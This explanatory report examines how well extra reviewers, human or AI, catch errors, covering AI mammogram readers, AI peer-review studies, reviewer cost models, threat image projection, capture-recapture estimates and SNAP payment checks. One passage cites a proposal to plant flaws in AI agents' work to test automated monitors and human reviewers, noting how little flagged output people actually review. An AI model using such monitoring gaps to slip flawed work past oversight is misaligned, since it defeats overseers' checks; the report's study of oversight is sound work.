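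In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of two radiologists with an AI was also noninferior. An even larger trial began in England in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). At least one radiologist will still read every scan (张, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, 2026).

### AI reviewers of text

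Reviewers of a text have many more kinds of error to look for than readers of a mammogram, and no later diagnosis shows what they missed, so researchers plant errors and count how many are caught. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and had general AI models and two commercial reviewing tools review them. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93.

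Pooling helped because the systems missed partly different errors, but their misses were far from independent. If the best systems from each of the five makers had missed errors independently, about 2 of the 100 errors would have got past all five. At least 7 did, since no system caught those. In all seven, Litvak had deleted something the paper needed, such as a statement that it reported every measure the researchers had used.

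Litvak did not measure false alarms. The systems in the results table made more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates, and somebody would have to sort through them to benefit from the 93 catches.

AI reviewers also make the same criticisms as one another more often than human reviewers do. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, written by the journals' own reviewers and by three AI models. They compared each criticism by one reviewer with each criticism by another. Two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of these comparisons, two people in about 3%, and a person and an AI in 5%. Part of the gap probably arises because AI reviews were limited to five criticisms, while people averaged about nine, and short lists of major problems overlap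 more than long lists.

When paired with a human reviewer, an AI was about as useful as a second person. It repeated 27% of the human's criticisms, and another human repeated 26%. No human had raised about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points, and the 45 scientists who rated the reviews judged 82% of these points correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that replacing one person on a panel with an AI hardly reduces the variety of criticism, but that replacing everyone would reduce it. The makers of the models used in both studies have since released better ones, so the detection rates are probably out of date. The overlap may persist, because newer models could improve in similar ways and still share their remaining weaknesses.

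### Can an AI check an AI's draft?

Many errors in AI drafts come from gaps or mistakes in what the model learned. A second model trained on much of the same text is likely to share them. If a draft gives a superseded dose that thousands of old web pages repeat, the second model may fail to flag it. Using the same model twice is even riskier. When Litvak ran the general models on the same papers three times, the repeat runs found no additional errors, so the models seem to have missed the same things each time. A second look can help people more, because their mistakes are often lapses. Fingerprint examiners avoided most of their own false exclusions when they looked again.

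In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested how well four AI models and 136 people could tell real photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence from AI-made images. The models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they recognised only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the best image generators. Their errors were strongly correlated, so a second model would have added little. People's errors were largely uncorrelated with the models', but people did no better than chance on images from that generator, so they would not have been a useful second check on those images either.

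A checker can overcome a gap in knowledge that both models share by using outside sources or tools. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. In the astrophysics papers, a system that had to retrieve and read the cited works caught 47% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. One model caught 79% of numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it could also run code. Retrieval gave no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models' training already covered that literature.

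None of these text studies tests an AI on errors that an AI made while writing. Planted errors probably make the checker look better than it would be on a real AI draft, because the writing model might have caught them. A similar model is more likely to miss the errors that the writing model failed to avoid.

A fair test would use real AI drafts whose errors experts had found by checking the sources, along with human drafts containing errors of similar kinds and difficulty. Researchers would give both sets to the model that wrote the AI drafts, a model from another company and human reviewers, all working separately. If an AI checker caught as large a share of the errors in the AI drafts as in the human ones, that would be good evidence that it has no special blind spot for AI errors. About 90 errors in each set would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 70% to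 50%. To learn whether the AI adds anything to a human reviewer, the researchers would also have to count the errors that both missed.

The experts would need to compile the list of errors without relying on AI. Litvak worked with an AI model to create the planted errors and used one to judge which ones each system caught. Zubeldia and colleagues also used AI for both tasks. A list made this way is unlikely to include an error that no current model can recognise, so missing that error would not lower a checker's score.

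## What makes an extra reviewer worth the cost?

An extra reviewer, whether a person or an AI, is worth adding if the harm prevented by catching errors that the other reviewers would miss outweighs the reviewer's time, the false alarms and the delay. The number of such errors is usually the hardest part to estimate.

### The rule applied to a policy paper

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a ministry uses an AI to draft a policy paper, the draft contains 10 serious errors, and one official reviewing it alone would catch 6. Adding a second reviewer costs €1,120: eight hours of work at €60 an hour, six false alarms that cost €40 each to resolve, and a two-day delay at €200 a day.

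| Extra reviewer | Errors newly caught | Worth the cost if an error does more harm than |
|---|---|---|
| A second person reads the whole paper, with as much overlap as the nurses in Westbrook's trial | 1.8 | €620 |
| The same, but both people relax and each catches a quarter fewer errors | 0.36 | €3,100 |
| A third person reads the whole paper, and nobody relaxes | 0.8 | €1,400 |
| A second person opens the cited sources, which the first never did | 2.4 | €470 |

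The last row assumes that three of the four remaining errors misrepresent a source and that the second person catches 80% of those. If a published error costs the ministry €1,000 on average, the ministry should add the second reader or the source checker, but not the third reader.

In the second row, where both people relax, the second still reports about 1.9 errors that the first missed, slightly more than when neither relaxes. But the first would have caught most of those if he had been working alone. The ministry could easily overlook this problem, because a log of the second reviewer's catches can make her look useful when she adds almost nothing.

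Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections*, had 16 professional designers inspect a software design, then combined their results into simulated teams of 2 to 15. The best team size was larger when errors were expensive to find later, and smaller when the team also had to hold long meetings. Two people were far too few even under modest assumptions. Members of a simulated team can't slack off as members of a real one might, so the results make large teams look better than they would be.

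### Who reads what

Suppose two officials have four hours each to review a paper. Both could read all of it, each could read half at half the speed, or one could spend eight hours reviewing the whole paper. In Lijo's model of checking, someone who misses 40% of errors in four hours misses 16% in eight. All three arrangements therefore catch 84% of errors if the officials search independently, so the choice between them depends on factors the model leaves out.

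Having both officials read the whole paper is better when they know different things, since a lawyer may notice what an economist would miss. Either may also spot that page 3 contradicts page 30. Splitting the paper should discourage loafing, because each official is the only reader of their part, but if one skips a page, nobody reads it. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) suggest in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* that many software teams avoid dividing reviews because they fear losing this redundancy. Using a single reviewer saves the time a second would spend learning the subject, but that reviewer may get tired and will have the same blind spots however long they read.

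Porter and colleagues tested team size on a real project at the telecoms company Lucent. Over 18 months they randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each of 88 inspections of new code, and sent some of the code to two teams. Neither the number of reviewers nor the use of a second team significantly changed how many defects were found, but some arrangements caused long delays. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, describe the results differently, saying that two reviewers did significantly better than one and about as well as four. On either account, the experiment offers little support for adding a third or fourth reviewer.

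More time may substitute for more people. Boodoo and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which three people who prepared slowly seemed to do as well as four who prepared quickly. False alarms also take up time. Boodoo and colleagues note that in Porter's experiment, about 80% of the issues reviewers raised before the team met were not real defects.

Reviewers may also do better if they know exactly which facts to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that produced no useful evidence. Asking a reviewer to "compare the unemployment rate on page 9 with the statistics office's table" is less likely to lead to a generic check than asking them to "review section 3". A similarly specific instruction helped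 nurses catch wrong-patient errors.

Giving reviewers different roles is not enough to make them find different errors. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin had people read software requirements from three assigned perspectives and found no significant difference in which defects each perspective covered. A person told to think like a tester still has the same knowledge and reads the same document. Giving the extra reviewer a source that the first reviewer lacked should make more difference, though the experiment did not test this.

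Whole teams can also find many of the same defects. Boodoo and colleagues describe an experiment in which nine teams of three students together found 78% of the defects, compared with 35% for an average team. If the teams' findings had been statistically independent, together they would have found 98%.

### Planting errors to measure reviewers

To use the cost rule, an employer needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch. Many airports measure this with threat image projection, software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the scans of real passengers' bags, typically 1–4% of them. If the screener raises the alarm, the software reveals that the threat was fictional and removes it, and the screener examines the bag again. Because real threats are very rare, the planted images also give screeners regular feedback and something to find.

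In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so planted-image scores can distinguish strong screeners from weak ones. But the screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than of the planted images.

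Some planted images are too easy because they look artificial, for example when a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found such flaws in about one image in six. They estimated that removing the poorly aligned images would raise the share of planted threats that screeners miss only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Artificial images therefore probably explain only a small part of the gap between planted images and covert tests.

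It is less clear whether planting threats makes screeners better at finding real ones. In Buser's data, detection of planted images rose over four years, but the screeners may simply have learned to recognise those images, and the study had no comparison group that worked without planted images. Planting can do harm if screeners come to think that every threat is a test, because they may then wrongly conclude that a bag is safe when the system shows that nothing was planted.

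Measuring one person this way takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that a rough comparison between screeners needed about 100 images per screener, and decisions with consequences for individuals needed more. An office that produces 20 papers a year could not plant that many errors for each reviewer, but it could measure its reviewers as a group. If they caught 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%.

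### When a planted error escapes

In January 2010 Slovak border police hid explosives in a passenger's luggage to train a sniffer dog. The dog's handler removed one package, was called away to another job and forgot the second, according to The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*. The plane carried about 85 grams of plastic explosive to Dublin. HeraldNet's *Slovak security test ends with explosives on plane* reports that the pilot took off despite knowing about the explosive, and that Slovakia took three days to explain the mistake to the Irish authorities. Irish police detained the passenger for several hours. French police had lost explosives in a similar exercise in Paris about six years earlier and never recovered them.

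A false figure planted in a policy paper could be published by mistake if the person who planted it is on holiday when the ministry publishes. A projected image doesn't carry this risk because it exists only on the screener's screen. The safest method is to plant the error in a copy, transfer the reviewer's genuine corrections to the original, and publish only the original. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, includes a similar precaution, in which the tester preserves a verified reference before introducing one known change.

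*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws in their own AI agents' work and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the people who review what the monitors flag. Outside testers have tried this on the monitors, but nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers. The test would need to cover both layers because most of the work never reaches a person. At Anthropic, people review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged each week.

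Britain's data regulator, the ICO, suggests something similar for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. Its *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as a way to check that human reviewers contribute something meaningful.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Two reviewers who can't see each other's marks can estimate how many errors they both missed without anyone deliberately planting errors. Biologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then check how many in the next catch are already marked. Software engineers began using the method for inspections in 1992, according to *capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

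Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, which suggests that he finds half of all errors. If so, his 10 are half of the total, which is 20. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two reviewers' counts divided by the number of errors they share. Their lists contain 16 different errors, so about 4 remain unfound.

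With counts this small, chance alone means the true total could easily be anywhere from 16 to about 25. The formula also fails if the reviewers find no errors in common, because it divides by zero. Douglas Chapman's correction avoids this by adding 1 to each count and subtracting 1 from the result. In this example it gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19.4.

The estimate is too low when reviewers share blind spots. In the earlier example, where each reviewer catches 90% of 10 easy errors and 30% of 10 hard ones, each finds 12 on average and they share 9, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 12 × 12 / 9 = 16. Together the reviewers have found 15 different errors, so the estimate implies that one remains when there are five. Their agreement on the easy errors makes them look more thorough than they are. The estimate also leaves out any error that neither reviewer could recognise, such as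 a false figure in a source they both trust.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that capture-recapture underestimated the number of faults remaining, and proposed a correction based on experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* used data from real inspections and found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

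El-Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic about using capture-recapture with two inspectors. In their simulations, Chapman's version usually led to better decisions about whether to inspect again than the common practice of never reinspecting, except when the two inspectors had already found most of the defects. The method works best when reviewers find some of the same errors, but not nearly all the same ones. Porter and colleagues abandoned it because their inspectors often found completely different defects.

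Dividing a document between reviewers therefore rules out capture-recapture, unless they also read some of the same pages. An employer should also remove false alarms before counting, because reviewers are unlikely to share them and unshared reports raise the estimate. If the estimate of remaining errors is still high, another review is probably worthwhile, but an estimate of zero may only mean that the reviewers think alike.

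### Reviewing a sample twice

An organisation can also save money by giving only some items a second review. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents are still wrong after the first review, and a second reviewer has time for 200. A random sample would include about 10 of the 50. If the organisation can identify risky documents well enough to include 30, a reviewer who catches 60% of the faulty documents they check will stop 18 instead of about 6.

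*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among documents that don't get a second review. The rate is π(1 − R)/(1 − b), where π is the share of all documents that are wrong, b is the share the organisation reviews again, and R is the share of the wrong documents included in that review. Here, random selection leaves errors in 5% of the 800 documents not reviewed again, and risk-based selection leaves errors in 2.5%.

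However, reviewing only risky documents doesn't reveal how many errors the rest contain. The organisation could reserve 20 of its 200 second reviews for documents chosen at random. If 5% of documents contained errors, a batch of 20 would have none 36% of the time, but monthly batches would add up to 240 documents a year. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in random samples of AI-written work, recording how long each defect took to find and whether a person had reviewed the work. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work could still mislead, because companies may send their riskiest work for review.

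### Checking food-benefit payments

In SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food, auditors thoroughly re-examine a random sample of cases to estimate each state's error rate, and some states also check selected cases before paying. From October 2027, a state whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs, which could be hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

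In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated three ways to choose what staff check before payment. In AI-only review, staff check only the discrepancies that an AI flags. In risk-based review, they search the cases that a statistical model ranks as most likely to be wrong. In combined review, they check the AI's flags first, then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

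The simulation assumes that checking a flag takes 5 minutes, that 80% of flags are real errors, and that staff correct 80% of those. At $40 an hour, each corrected error costs about $5. Searching one part of a case, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and finds the errors there half the time. If one search in five covers a part with an error, each error found costs about $67.

AI-only review is cheap, but it can't detect income that an applicant never reported. In California it quickly brought errors below 6%, but in Massachusetts staff ran out of flags to check before reaching that target. The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6% fell below that level.

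| Assumptions | AI-only | Risk-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| The AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| The AI can also detect unreported information | 27 | 25 | 27 |
| Staff correct 60% of real flags, not 80% | 17 | 25 | 24 |
| Searches succeed 80% of the time, not 50% | 19 | 27 | 27 |

Where both risk-based and combined review reached the target, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much. That ratio fell to 2.8 when searches succeeded 80% of the time. In five states, AI-only review could cost less than combined review.

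Under combined review, staff never search a flagged case for errors that the AI missed, so this method did slightly worse than risk-based review when staff corrected only 60% of real flags. In a variant where staff also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 jurisdictions reached the target, but usually at a higher cost.

The simulation uses real error records, but no AI read any case files, so the AI's detection rate is an assumption. It also leaves out the cost of building the system and the possibility that staff may check less carefully because an AI has already reviewed the case. In the model, false flags take up staff time, but they could also delay a family's food benefits or force the family to find more documents. Chohlas-Wood recommends comparing an AI's flags with human assessments of real case files, then running pilots that measure these delays as well as errors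 and costs.
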